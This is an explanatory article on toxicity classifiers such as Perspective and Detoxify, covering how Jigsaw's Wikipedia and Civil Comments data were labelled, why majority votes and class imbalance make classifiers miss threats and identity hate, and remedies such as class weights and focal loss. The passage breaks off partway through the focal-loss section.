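# Toxicity classifiers and the severe and identity-targeted hate they miss

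## How a toxicity classifier works and what it means to miss a comment

A toxicity classifier is a program that takes a piece of text, usually an online comment, and returns numbers estimating how likely readers are to find it rude, insulting, threatening or hateful. News sites, discussion forums, games companies and social media platforms use the numbers to decide which comments to remove, which to show to a human moderator and which to publish. They use classifiers mainly because of the volume of comments. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) points out that online posts can overwhelm manual review and that the work can do moderators serious psychological harm. Many platforms rushed to adopt automated moderation in the first weeks of the Covid-19 pandemic, according to *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* (York and McSherry, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier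 Foundation, a digital-rights group.

Every toxicity classifier lets some harmful comments through, often attacks on people for their race, religion, gender, sexuality or disability. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services and found that all five let through too much hate speech that avoids slurs.

### Toxicity, hate speech and the six labels

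Most of these classifiers score toxicity, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language that is likely to make people leave a discussion. This definition comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit that runs Perspective, the best-known toxicity-scoring service. Hate speech is an attack on a person or group because of a characteristic such as race, religion, gender, sexuality or disability.

Toxicity and hate speech overlap but are not the same. "This edit is garbage and so are you" is toxic, but it attacks nobody's race or religion. A calm sentence that ties a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin, like one in the 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues, is plainly hate speech but contains no rude words. Whether it also counts as toxic depends on how broadly one interprets "unreasonable". Hartmann and colleagues treat hate speech as a kind of toxicity, which works in theory, but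 a program trained to find rudeness may miss hatred. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 research papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) object to studies that use the toxicity score to measure hate speech without mentioning the difference.

Labels finer than "toxic" are meant to close some of that gap. The best-known set comes from the Jigsaw Wikipedia dataset, which contains comments from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles. Jigsaw released it for a public competition that began in 2017. The training portion has 159,571 comments, according to TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library. Each comment is marked 0 or 1 for each of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate. A comment can have any number of these labels, and the format allows it to be marked as identity hate but not as toxic. The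 example record in Hugging Face's *JigsawToxicityPred*, a description of the same data, has a 1 for identity hate and a 0 for everything else.

Perspective uses similar labels with slightly different names. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* lists toxicity, severe toxicity, insult, profanity, identity attack, threat and sexually explicit. "Identity attack" and "identity hate" are the labels closest to hate speech, though the boundaries are not sharp. Jigsaw defines each label in one sentence, and Hartmann and colleagues criticize it in their 2026 review for not explaining how the labels relate to one another or to toxicity as a whole.

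### From a comment to six scores

Suppose someone posts this comment on a Wikipedia talk page: "Everyone from that church is an idiot and should stay off this page." The wording is mild by internet standards, but it insults people for their religion, so a careful reader would give it the labels toxic, insult and identity hate.

A neural network works on numbers, so the software first cuts the text into units called tokens and gives each one an index number. In many classifiers, the tokens are words and word fragments from a fixed list. Such a list covers "church" and "idiot" well enough, but "1d!ot" breaks into odd pieces. For this reason, the model described in *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) starts from raw bytes, the small units in which computers store text. At each position in the comment, the model scores blocks of one to four bytes and blends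 them in proportion to their scores, so it learns its own word fragments during training. Jigsaw put this model into service for ten new languages in December 2021, but at that point kept older models for English and the other languages it already supported.

Next, the network replaces each token with a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a Transformer, the now common design, each layer recomputes every token's vector using the others around it, so the vector for "idiot" can also depend on "everyone" and "church". After the last layer, the software reduces these vectors to a single vector, *h*, which represents the whole comment.

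Each of the six labels has its own set of weights, which the model multiplies with *h* to give a raw number, *z*. A function called the sigmoid squeezes *z* into the range between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A *z* of 0 gives a score of 0.5. Large positive values approach 1 and large negative values approach 0. For the comment about the church, a classifier might produce these invented numbers:

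| Label | z | Score | Flagged at 0.5 | Deserves the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 2.3 | 0.91 | yes | yes |
| Severe toxic | −3.5 | 0.03 | no | no |
| Obscene | −1.3 | 0.21 | no | no |
| Threat | −3.2 | 0.04 | no | no |
| Insult | 1.3 | 0.79 | yes | yes |
| Identity hate | −0.8 | 0.31 | no | yes |

The scores can add up to 2.29 because the six sigmoids are independent. If the program had to choose one label out of six, the scores would add up to 1. Here, "toxic" and "identity hate" can both score high, but a high score for "toxic" does not raise the score for "identity hate". Slides that Jigsaw presented at Data Council, a data conference, show an example with scores of 0.9 for toxicity, 0.2 for attack on identity and 0.1 for severe toxicity.

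During training, the software computes a penalty for each label on each comment of −ln(score) if the comment deserves the label and −ln(1 − score) if it does not. It then adjusts the weights to reduce the total penalty. In the example, the penalty is 0.09 for "toxic" and 1.17 for the mistaken "identity hate" score of 0.31, so this comment would change the identity-hate weights much more than the toxic ones. Lees and colleagues train Perspective's newer models with the same kind of penalty.

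A trained toxicity classifier does more than match a list of swear words, though swear words strongly affect its scores. Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?* introduces Detoxify, a free classifier that the company trained on Jigsaw's data. Detoxify gives "Women are not as smart as men" a toxicity score of 91%, even though the sentence contains no profanity.

Rieder and Skop warn that Perspective's scores express how likely a reader is to perceive an attribute such as toxicity, not how severe the comment is. According to a passage of Jigsaw's documentation that a user quotes on GitHub, a toxicity score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" means that 8 out of 10 people would call the comment toxic. But Hartmann and colleagues report in their 2026 review that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments that was half toxic and half harmless. No real comment section has a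 mix like that, so a score probably can't be read as a share of readers. Under either interpretation, a silly insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half the readers would overlook.

Perspective also scores each comment alone, without the thread around it or any information about who wrote it and to whom. Hartmann and colleagues report that it scored only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit absent from the published documentation. A hateful sentence at the end of a long post would therefore not have affected the score.

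### From a score to an action

The classifier only produces scores. Whoever runs the website sets a threshold for each label, and the software flags a comment when a score reaches it. The 0.5 in the table is just an example. ThemeHouse's *Google Perspective Integration Options* describes a forum plugin that flags a comment if even one label is over its threshold. The plugin would flag the comment about the church because of its toxicity and insult scores. But the plugin's labels include flirtation and not identity attack, so a forum that relies on it cannot flag a comment as an attack on a group, even when Perspective could supply that score.

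Sites differ in what they do after the classifier flags a comment. Some send every comment to a moderator with the scores attached. Others use the software to handle the clear cases and send a moderator only the comments close to the threshold. A small blog may simply delete every flagged comment. Jigsaw advises against this last approach because machine-learning models will always make some mistakes.

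Jigsaw (2021) describes how its clients used its toxicity scores. *The New York Times* built a tool that sorts comments for its moderators and approves those most likely to pass a manual review. FACEIT, a gaming platform, used the score to warn or ban players, who could appeal to a human. The Portuguese publisher Cofina cut its human moderation by 60%. Coral, a commenting system owned by Vox Media, warned people before they posted, and in a controlled study with the newspaper group McClatchy, 40% of users changed their comment in response. These are a vendor's success stories, and none of the figures covers hate speech that the scores missed. The omission matters because a hateful comment with a low score is only delayed if moderators read everything, but is published before any moderator sees it if software approves low-scoring comments.

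### Misses, false positives, recall and precision

A miss, or false negative, is a comment that deserves a label but does not get it. A false positive is a harmless comment that the classifier flags. For example, Detoxify gives "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" a toxicity score of 99.7%, which drops to 0.05% when the word "stupid" is removed.

To count these errors, one needs comments that people have already judged. Take 10,000 invented comments, of which 100 deserve the label "identity hate":

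| | Deserves the label | Does not deserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as identity hate | 60 | 20 |
| Not flagged as identity hate | 40 | 9,880 |

Recall is the share of hateful comments that the classifier flags. Here it flags 60 out of 100, so recall is 60%, and the miss rate, the share it fails to flag, is 40%. Precision is the share of flagged comments that are actually hateful, which here is 60 out of 80, or 75%. Recall matters most to the people under attack, while precision matters most to people whose harmless comments might be removed.

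Accuracy, the share of all 10,000 decisions that were right, is 99.4%, but a program that never flagged anything would score 99.0%. When a category is this rare, accuracy is almost useless for measuring misses.

### Complete misses and label misses

The 40 misses in the table are of two kinds. Suppose the classifier flagged 25 of them as "toxic", as it did the comment about the church, and didn't flag the other 15 at all. The 25 are label misses, because the classifier caught the comments but didn't label them as identity hate. The 15 are complete misses. Recall for identity hate is 60% however the 40 are split, but in this example the classifier flagged 85 of the 100 hateful comments under at least one label.

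The harm from a label miss depends on what the site does with flagged comments. If the classifier flags a threat such as "I know which door you leave by" only as "toxic", a site that deletes everything toxic will still delete it, and its users may never notice the error. On a site where moderators work through a queue, the right label would have moved the threat to the front. Without that label, it sits among hundreds of rude remarks about football, and a moderator may reach it hours late.

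A comment that the classifier misses completely never enters a review queue. If the first example were reworded as "People from that church should leave the editing to those who can think", every score could plausibly fall below 0.5. The comment would then stay up unless someone reported it, and the person who has to read it first would often be a member of the church.

Published results tend to blur the distinction between missing a comment completely and missing only some of its labels. In *Neo* (2021), a paper about displaying classifier errors, a deliberately simple model trained on the Wikipedia comments caught only about 2,000 of the roughly 5,000 toxic comments in its test set, and it missed many of the severe ones. The nearly 3,000 misses are for the label "toxic" alone, so some of those comments may have triggered "obscene" or "insult" instead. (Modern classifiers do better than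 this model, which its makers call naive.) Merging the labels, on the other hand, can hide label misses. *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* (2020) counts a comment as positive if it has any of the six labels. A system tested that way gets full credit for calling a threat an insult, so the test can detect only complete misses.

### The rise and closure of Perspective

Much of what researchers know about these errors comes from Perspective, a service that Jigsaw launched in February 2017. Jigsaw began in 2010 as a think tank called Google Ideas. Rieder and Skop trace Perspective to a meeting between Jigsaw's staff and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the world of video games. The staff concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, and the definition of toxicity still reflects that idea. Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle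 toxic comments* (2017) reported that Jigsaw tested Perspective with *The New York Times*, *The Guardian*, *The Economist* and Wikipedia. The pitch to publishers was partly financial. Google's launch announcement, *When computers learn to swear*, noted that sorting through millions of comments took so much money and labour that many news sites had closed their comment sections.

By February 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day, its reported peak. *Le Monde* and *El País* were partners by then, and it eventually covered 18 languages. It was free and quick, and it launched in the year Germany passed a law requiring platforms to remove clearly illegal content. It was also used outside comment sections. Jigsaw's Lucy Vasserman explained in Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic used it to check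 their language models' output and to remove harmful text from training data. Anything Perspective missed could pass those checks too.

Perspective closes on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw offers clients no direct help in moving elsewhere. Some had already left. *Discourse Google Perspective API*, a support thread for the Discourse forum software, reports that customers now sort comments with general-purpose language models. The loss is harder to repair for researchers, because Jigsaw retrained its models without keeping a public log of the changes or letting users stay on an older version, and nobody can rerun an old test after the shutdown. Hartmann and colleagues have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts so that some checking remains possible.

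The main alternatives are Detoxify, OpenAI's free moderation service, paid services from companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and "guard" models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, which apply a written policy that the user supplies. Detoxify was trained on the three datasets that Jigsaw released for its competitions, so Jigsaw's idea of toxicity will remain in use after Jigsaw's service ends.

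## How the training comments were collected and labelled

A toxicity classifier learns from comments that people have labelled. If those people overlook hateful comments, the classifier learns to miss similar ones. Jigsaw has released two large collections of labelled English comments, one from Wikipedia and one from news sites. Researchers have trained and tested many classifiers on both.

### Comments from Wikipedia

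*Ex Machina* (Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon, 2016) gives the best account of how Jigsaw gathered comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. Its dataset is labelled for personal attacks, a narrower category than toxicity. TensorFlow also cites the paper for the six-label competition data, but *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* points out that the competition came without a description of how its data was annotated, so some details of the procedure may differ.

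The team started with 63 million comments from 2004 to 2015. They took 37,611 at random, and annotators found personal attacks in only 0.9% of them. A classifier needs more examples of attacks, so the team added 78,126 comments by users whom Wikipedia had blocked for personal attacks, taking five comments from around the time of each block. Annotators labelled 16.9% of this second batch as attacks.

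That works out to about 340 attacks from the random batch and 13,200 from the blocked users, so about 97% of the attacks in the data came from people Wikipedia's moderators had already blocked. A user who insinuated things about Jews or Muslims in measured language and was never blocked could enter the data only through the random batch. Jigsaw probably enriched the competition data in a similar way, since almost 10% of those comments are toxic.

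The annotators were paid workers on Crowdflower, a site for small online tasks. They were asked "Does the comment contain a personal attack or harassment?" and could tick whether the target was the recipient or a third party, or whether the writer was only quoting an attack. The options did not include race, religion or any other group. For the companion toxicity data, *Wikipedia Talk Labels*, annotators judged whether each comment was a toxic or healthy contribution.

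Wulczyn and colleagues gave each worker a ten-question test and removed anyone who scored below 70%, which was about the worst 2%. At least ten people judged every comment, but they agreed only moderately. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.45, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Pachinger, Goldzycher and colleagues note in *A Disaggregated Dataset on English Offensiveness Containing Spans* (2025) that the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667, but that scores around 0.5 are normal for toxicity.

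A comment in the competition data has a label only if a majority of its annotators chose that label. The file does not include the individual votes.

### The six labels and how they overlap

*DAPI* (Cho, Kim and Ko, 2025), a paper on making language models less toxic, gives the number of training comments for every label except severe toxic. The severe-toxic count and the overlaps below are not in the paper, but anyone can check them by counting rows in the public training file.

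| Label | Comments | Share of all 159,571 | Also toxic | Not toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 15,294 | 9.6% | – | – |
| Obscene | 8,449 | 5.3% | 7,926 | 523 |
| Insult | 7,877 | 4.9% | 7,344 | 533 |
| Severe toxic | 1,595 | 1.0% | 1,595 | 0 |
| Identity hate | 1,405 | 0.9% | 1,302 | 103 |
| Threat | 478 | 0.3% | 449 | 29 |

Every severe-toxic comment is also labelled toxic, but 103 identity-hate comments (7%) are not, and 54 of those have no other label. *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024) describes obscene, threat, insult and identity hate as sub-labels of toxic and severe toxic, which is nearly right, although 931 comments have at least one of these four labels without being labelled toxic. A site that used only the toxicity score would miss the 103 identity-hate comments even if its classifier reproduced the annotators' toxic labels perfectly.

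The severe-toxic label is narrower than its name suggests. Of the 1,595 severe-toxic comments, 1,517 are also labelled obscene, so the label mostly covers extreme abuse that contains swearing. Only 313 of the 1,405 identity-hate comments and 112 of the 478 threats are labelled severe-toxic. A classifier could predict this label accurately and still give most threats a low severe-toxicity score.

Cho and colleagues count 5,707 toxic comments at the mild end, with none of the four finer labels for obscenity, insult, threat or identity hate. These make up more than a third of all toxic comments. A model trained on this data to detect toxicity is given four times as many of them as examples of identity hate.

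The competition's test set adds 63,978 comments. Subtracting the training counts from the totals in *Generalisation of Cyberbullying Detection* leaves 712 test comments marked as identity hate and 211 marked as threats. Every published miss rate for threats on this test set is therefore calculated from about two hundred comments.

### Comments from news sites

Civil Comments was a commenting plugin that about 50 English-language news sites used between 2015 and 2017. When the company closed, it published its archive, and Jigsaw paid people to label it. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues introduced the resulting dataset of 1.8 million comments in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019).

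Annotators rated each comment "Very Toxic", "Toxic", "Hard to Say" or "Not Toxic", and answered further questions about subtypes such as threats and identity attacks. For about 450,000 comments, they also recorded which genders, religions, races, sexual orientations and disabilities the writer mentioned. Jigsaw used earlier models to pick some of these comments so that annotators would see identity content often. The subset therefore doesn't reliably show how often people discuss each group.

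Most comments had three to ten annotators, and a few had many more. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) attributes the extra ratings to accuracy checks. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reported that Jigsaw later released the individual votes of almost 9,000 raters, which allows researchers to study disagreement among the raters in this collection.

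Civil Comments labels each comment's toxicity with a fraction instead of 0 or 1. The fraction is the share of annotators who chose "Toxic" or "Very Toxic" (Vaidya, Mai and Ning, 2019, *Empirical Analysis of Multi-Task Learning for Reducing Identity Bias*), so a vote for "Hard to Say" lowers it as much as a vote for "Not Toxic". For example, a comment that calls a woman "nuts" and asks who would read a book by a woman has a toxicity of 0.83 (Reichert, Qiu and Bayrooti, 2019, *Reading Between the Demographic Lines*).

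Many researchers then convert the fractions back into yes-or-no labels by counting anything from 0.5 upwards as toxic, which makes 8% of the comments toxic. The subtypes also have fractions, and the threshold has a stronger effect on them. A comment that nine out of ten annotators call toxic but only four call severely toxic is labelled toxic (0.9) but not severely toxic (0.4). Few annotators choose the harshest description, so very few comments reach 0.5 for severe toxicity, and applying the threshold to that label leaves almost no positive examples to train on.

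Annotators had to judge each comment without seeing the one it replied to, according to TensorFlow. "Typical of them" could be about a football team or about Muslims, depending on the earlier comment. Jigsaw later had annotators label about 10,000 comments with the earlier comment shown. It also had them relabel about 50,000 comments for covert offensiveness, with categories such as sarcasm and microaggression. TensorFlow's page has a warning from June 2022 about possible errors in that subset.

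### How a majority vote erases a coded attack

A hypothetical comment under an article about a bank failure reads, "Funny how the same tribe always walks away richer." Some readers will recognise an old slander against Jews, while others will see a complaint about bankers.

Suppose a quarter of potential annotators would recognise the slander, and Jigsaw picks ten annotators at random. There is a 94% chance that at least one votes "toxic", but only an 8% chance that at least five do. The 0.5 cut would therefore nearly always discard the evidence of the attack in the raw votes.

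Using more annotators per comment reduces careless mistakes, but it makes a slander that most annotators don't recognise even more likely to be missed. If three-quarters of the annotator pool sees nothing wrong with a comment, the chance that a majority of three annotators recognises the slander is 16%. With a hundred annotators, it is practically zero, because a larger sample reflects the pool more closely.

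*Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of how the choice of raters affects toxicity labels. The team recruited 17,280 adults in the United States through Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, and had them rate comments in sets of 20 on a scale from "Not at all toxic" to "Extremely toxic". The 107,620 comments came from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan, and five people rated each one. The team selected comments from across the whole range of Perspective scores, but took more from the middle and upper-middle, where raters in a pilot had disagreed most.

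All five raters gave the same answer for only 15% of the comments. A difference between "slightly" and "moderately" toxic counts as disagreement, and ordinary comments would presumably produce more agreement, since the team deliberately favoured contested ones. But even among comments with a median rating of "Not at all toxic", at least one rater disagreed 72% of the time.

Kumar and colleagues then estimated how much each trait changed the odds that a person would rate a random comment as at least moderately toxic, with the other traits held constant:

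| Trait of the rater | Odds compared with the reference group |
|---|---|
| Religion is very important to them | 1.84 times |
| LGBTQ+ | 1.64 times |
| Has been a target of toxic comments | 1.48 times |
| Racial or ethnic minority | 1.13 times |
| Has seen others become targets | 0.78 times |

If 25% of other raters find a comment toxic, odds 1.64 times as high mean that about 35% of LGBTQ+ raters do. This difference would change few majority votes unless LGBTQ+ people made up a large part of the panel, and they were 16% of this sample. The study measured reactions to comments in general, so it does not show that LGBTQ+ raters recognise coded homophobia that others miss, although Kumar and colleagues think that experience of harassment may have this effect. The estimate for racial and ethnic minorities is small, which suggests that a more diverse panel would not catch much more hate unless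 people from the targeted group rated the comments.

Annotators disagreed even more about categories. When all five raters found a comment toxic, they ticked identical categories only 0.4% of the time. The typical panel scored 0.10 on Fleiss' kappa, an agreement measure on which 0 also means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. This disagreement can cause label misses. If all five raters find a comment toxic but only two tick "identity attack", a majority rule keeps the toxic label and removes the identity one.

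In a blog post, Rob (2017) discusses a critic's finding that 65% of the people who labelled the Wikipedia comments were men and that non-native English speakers were over-represented. He replies that anyone can test whether this matters, because the released data includes some demographic details. Kumar and colleagues found no significant difference between men and women, so the surplus of men may matter less than it seems. The language skew may matter more, since non-native speakers can easily miss coded references in English.

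Nobody outside Jigsaw can run such a test on Perspective's training data. Hartmann and colleagues report in their 2026 review that Jigsaw did not document the annotators' demographics.

### What Jigsaw asked the annotators to judge

Jigsaw's published definition of toxicity has two parts, rudeness and the likelihood of driving people away, and a comment must meet both. Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotation instructions accept either part alone, so Perspective learned from labels that don't match the definition its users read. (The Civil Comments options, as Reichert and colleagues paraphrase them, do seem to require both parts, so the rule may have varied between projects.)

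The looser rule should help with polite hatred. A courteous claim that immigrants are less intelligent may not strike everyone as rude, but it could easily drive immigrants out of a discussion, which is enough for it to count as toxic under the looser rule. However, annotators have to guess who would leave, and those outside the targeted group may well guess that nobody would.

The word "toxic" also leads people to focus on rudeness. Before their main study, Kumar and colleagues asked people what they look for when deciding whether a comment is toxic. About 60% mentioned insults or demeaning language, and only about a third mentioned racism, hate speech or attacks on identity. When the question used "hateful" instead of "toxic", that share rose to about 40%. Each group had fewer than 80 people, but the results suggest that changing the question would only partly solve the problem.

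### How a wrong label hides its own miss

When annotators label a hateful comment as harmless, the training penalty for it is −ln(1 − score). A correct score of 0.8 gets a penalty of 1.61, while a score of 0.05 gets only 0.05. Training therefore adjusts the weights to lower the score for that comment and for others with similar wording.

The same kind of error also affects the test, because researchers usually test a classifier on comments from the same collection as its training comments, labelled by the same pool of annotators. Suppose a test set contains 100 hateful comments, and the annotators labelled 20 of them as harmless. The classifier flags 60 of the other 80 and none of the 20. Its measured recall is 60 out of 80, or 75%, but its true recall is 60%.

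A better classifier might flag those same 60 and also ten of the mislabelled 20. Its true recall would be 70%, but its measured recall would stay at 75%, and the ten extra comments would count as false positives, so its measured results would look worse than the first classifier's.

*Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) describes how researchers come to treat majority votes as the truth when they grade a model. It is easy to prove that a photograph of a kayak is mislabelled, but whether a toxicity label is wrong is often a matter of opinion. Hartmann and colleagues similarly conclude that, because most toxicity benchmarks use labels from the annotation scheme behind Perspective's training data, a good result mainly shows that Perspective reproduces that scheme.

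When researchers reread a classifier's apparent errors, they often find that the label is wrong or doubtful. *Cross-Domain Toxic Spans Detection* (2023) covers programs that mark the exact toxic words in a comment. Labels were doubtful in 23.5% of the sampled errors on news comments from the Civil Comments archive and in 40.9% of those on HateXplain, a hate speech dataset. *Exploring ChatGPT for Toxicity Detection in GitHub* (2023) reports 46 human labelling errors among ChatGPT's apparent mistakes on programmers' comments, including comments that ChatGPT had flagged and annotators had labelled harmless.

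Pachinger and colleagues checked the Wikipedia data by having master's students relabel 1,983 of the comments, most of them with five votes each. The new labels broadly matched Jigsaw's, but the students found neither toxicity nor vulgar language in 155 comments that Jigsaw had labelled toxic. The team reread 50 of the 155 and judged 14 to be plainly harmless. Most of the others were borderline, lacked context or depended on how broadly one defines toxicity.

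All of these errors are false positives. The team also left out comments with the severe-toxic and identity-hate labels, so the review gives no estimate of how many hateful comments Jigsaw's annotators labelled harmless. That number would be the most useful, but getting it would require showing a large sample of comments labelled harmless to people from the groups those comments mention.

### Majority labels or all the votes

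Majority labels are useful because a site must either publish a comment or not, and a majority vote gives it one answer that it can explain. The vote also filters out careless mistakes. Wulczyn and colleagues tried larger panels and found little improvement beyond ten people, so ten votes give a fairly stable label.

A rule that gives more weight to minority votes applies to every minority of raters. Raters to whom religion is very important show the strongest effect in the table of raters' traits. Some of them may be recognising attacks on their faith, and others may be objecting to swearing, which they were more likely than other raters to tick. Lowering the threshold for "toxic" would give both kinds of vote more influence and lead to the removal of more harmless comments.

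A majority label treats a 6–4 split among annotators the same as a 10–0 split, which is a reason to keep the individual votes. To test whether this loss of information matters, Wulczyn and colleagues trained four pairs of simple models. In each pair, one model was trained on majority labels and the other on the share of annotators who saw an attack. The model trained on shares was better in all four pairs, even at predicting the majority label. For their best design, the ROC AUC (the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless comment) rose from 95.9% to 96.6%. The gain is small, but it suggests that keeping the disagreement need not reduce accuracy.

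Pachinger and colleagues built labels that deliberately favour the minority vote. They call a comment harmless only if at most one annotator voted "toxic" and at least two voted "not toxic". They discard comments with two "toxic" votes and two or three "not toxic" votes, and treat the remaining comments as toxic if they have enough votes. RoBERTa, a language model, reached an F1 of 0.90 on these labels, which shows that a model can learn them. However, the team had discarded many of the hardest comments and did not train a comparison model on majority labels, so it is unclear whether the method reduces the number of toxic comments that classifiers miss.

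Kumar and colleagues gave each rater a personal threshold for Perspective's score, which improved accuracy by 86% on average. Thresholds for demographic groups improved it by only 22%, which fits the modest size of most group differences. Personal thresholds suit a filter that hides comments from one reader, but they don't help a news site decide what to publish for everyone.

Keeping the votes also has a limited effect on coded hate. Suppose three out of ten annotators recognise the remark about the "tribe" and the bank. With a majority label, training pushes its score towards 0. With the vote share *y* as the label, the penalty becomes −*y* ln(score) − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − score), which is smallest when the score equals *y*, here 0.3. Training then favours a higher score for the remark than for a harmless one, so a moderator who sorts comments by score would reach it sooner. But a site that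 flags only comments scoring 0.5 or more would still publish it.

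## Why classifiers learn rare labels poorly

Even if annotators had labelled every Wikipedia comment correctly, the worst abuse would still be rare in the training data. Cho and colleagues count only 478 threats among 159,571 comments. Henning, Beluch and colleagues (2022) write in *A Survey of Methods for Addressing Class Imbalance* that language-processing models tend to do badly on categories with so few examples, and that the right remedy for a particular task is hard to find.

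### How the penalties add up

Added up over the six labels, the training penalty for one comment is:

L = −Σₖ [*y*ₖ ln(*p*ₖ) + (1 − *y*ₖ) ln(1 − *p*ₖ)]

Here *p*ₖ is the score for label *k*, and *y*ₖ is 1 if the comment has that label and 0 if it doesn't. This penalty is called binary cross-entropy.

Each comment then moves the raw number *z* for a label up or down in proportion to *y* − *p*. If a new model starts with threat scores near 0.5, *y* − *p* is about 0.5 for a threat and −0.5 for any other comment. The other comments outnumber the threats 333 to 1, so the scores fall until the upward and downward changes balance. If the model can't yet tell threats from other comments, this happens when every comment has a score of 478/159,571, or about 0.003.

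A model that scores every comment only by how common each of the six labels is finds no threats, but its average penalty for the threat label has already dropped 97%, from 0.69 to 0.02. "Toxic" accounts for 37% of the remaining penalty across all labels, and "threat" for 2%. The three rarest labels together account for 15%. Most of the further reduction available therefore comes from getting better at the common labels.

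The model also sees threats only now and then. Training software works through the comments in small batches and adjusts the weights after each one. With 64 comments to a batch, about one batch in six contains a threat, while nearly every batch contains a toxic comment. Mohammad (2025), in *CoGate-LSTM*, writes the adjustment from a batch of *N* comments as a weighted average:

adjustment = (*N*_rare / *N*) × *g*_rare + (*N*_other / *N*) × *g*_other

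Each *g* is the average correction from that group of comments. A single threat in a batch of 64 comments has a weight of 1/64. Mohammad calls this effect gradient dilution.

Dilution is only part of the explanation, because once scores have fallen to 0.003, a threat pushes up by 0.997, while the other 63 comments in its batch push down by only 0.19 in total. After that, threat scores stay low mainly because some harmless comments resemble threats. Suppose the word "kill" appears in 100 threats and in 400 harmless comments such as "kill this paragraph". If the model has no other clue, the penalty is smallest when all 500 comments score 0.2. That score is correct as a probability, but a site that flags comments at 0.5 would miss all 100 threats. To do better, the model has to learn what distinguishes the threats from the harmless comments, and it can't learn much about that from only 100 threats.

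### Features that serve the common labels

All six scores come from the same vector *h*, so the correction sent back to the shared layers during training is the sum of (*p*ₖ − *y*ₖ) × *w*ₖ over the six labels, where *w*ₖ is the set of weights for label *k*. "Toxic", "obscene" and "insult" make up 90% of positive labels in the training file, so the shared layers mostly learn features that help with those three. Profanity is among the most useful of these features.

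The public training file shows how far profanity alone would get a model with the rare labels. Imagine a classifier that knows only whether a comment has the obscene label. Its best possible scores would be:

| Label | Score for an obscene comment | Score for any other comment |
|---|---|---|
| Severe toxic | 0.18 | 0.0005 |
| Identity hate | 0.12 | 0.0025 |
| Threat | 0.04 | 0.001 |

An identity attack without obscenity would score about one-fiftieth as high as one with it. The model would need other features to find such attacks, but the file has only 373 identity-hate comments and 177 threats without the obscene label to learn from. Profanity also can't separate the worst abuse from ordinary swearing. Nearly all severe-toxic comments are obscene, but fewer than one in five obscene comments is severe-toxic.

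Sharing layers also has benefits. Slurs often appear in comments labeled as insults, and what the model learns from those comments carries over to identity hate. Many classifiers also start from BERT, a Transformer pretrained on large amounts of ordinary text. It has features for much besides profanity before training on toxicity labels, so it needs fewer labeled examples to use them.

An older error analysis fits the idea that classifiers rely on profanity. In *Challenges for Toxic Comment Classification*, van Aken, Risch and colleagues (2018) combined several neural networks with logistic regression and read 200 of the toxic comments that the combined system missed. Half contained no common swear word or hate word, as in "she looks like a horse". Rare or misspelled words appeared in 30%, rhetorical questions in 21%, metaphors or comparisons in 16%, and sarcasm or irony in 11%. A comment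 could belong to several of these groups. Of 200 harmless comments that the system had flagged, 60% contained swear words.

The analysis covers only the label "toxic" on the Wikipedia data, so it does not show how the system missed comments with rare labels, such as threats or identity hate. The team also doubted the original label for 23% of the misses and 53% of the false positives. The models predate BERT-style classifiers, so the percentages may not hold for current classifiers.

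### Changing the penalty

The simplest remedy is to multiply the penalty for rare examples by a larger number. A common formula for the weight of class *i* is

weight = *N* / (*C* × *N*ᵢ)

where *N* is the number of comments, *C* the number of classes and *N*ᵢ the number of comments in the class. *Hate Speech Classification In Roman Urdu* (2026) applies it to a dataset with 13,097 toxic comments out of 72,771, which gives a weight of 2.78 for toxic comments and 0.61 for the rest. Threats on Wikipedia are much rarer, so the same formula gives them a weight of 167, against 0.50 for everything else.

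With these weights, a model that bases its scores only on how common threats are gives every comment a score of 0.5 instead of 0.003. A comment with a 1% chance of being a threat scores 0.77, so a site that flags comments at 0.5 would flag 99 harmless comments of this kind for every real threat. In an ideal model, full weighting has the same effect as lowering the threshold to 0.003, so developers who use it usually need milder weights or a higher threshold.

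Mohammad's tests of simpler models on the label "toxic" roughly illustrate the trade-off between missing toxic comments and flagging harmless ones. A linear model with class weights missed 418 toxic comments and wrongly flagged 1,765 harmless ones. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, missed 1,715 and wrongly flagged only 81. The weights explain only part of this gap, because the two methods also differ in other ways.

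Class weights treat all threats alike, including those the model already recognises. In *Focal Loss for Dense Object Detection*, Lin, Goyal and colleagues (2017) proposed a penalty that depends on how well the model handles each example. They were detecting objects in photographs, where a program may check about 100,000 positions per image, nearly all of them background. The program gets most of these right, but their small penalties add up. The same can happen with threats. If all 478 threats score 0.1 and the other 159,093 comments score 0.01, the penalties total 1,101 for the threats and 1,599 for the other comments, even though the model is right about all of the other comments.

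Focal loss multiplies each penalty by a factor that shrinks as the model improves:

penalty = −(1 − *p*ₜ)^γ ln(*p*ₜ)

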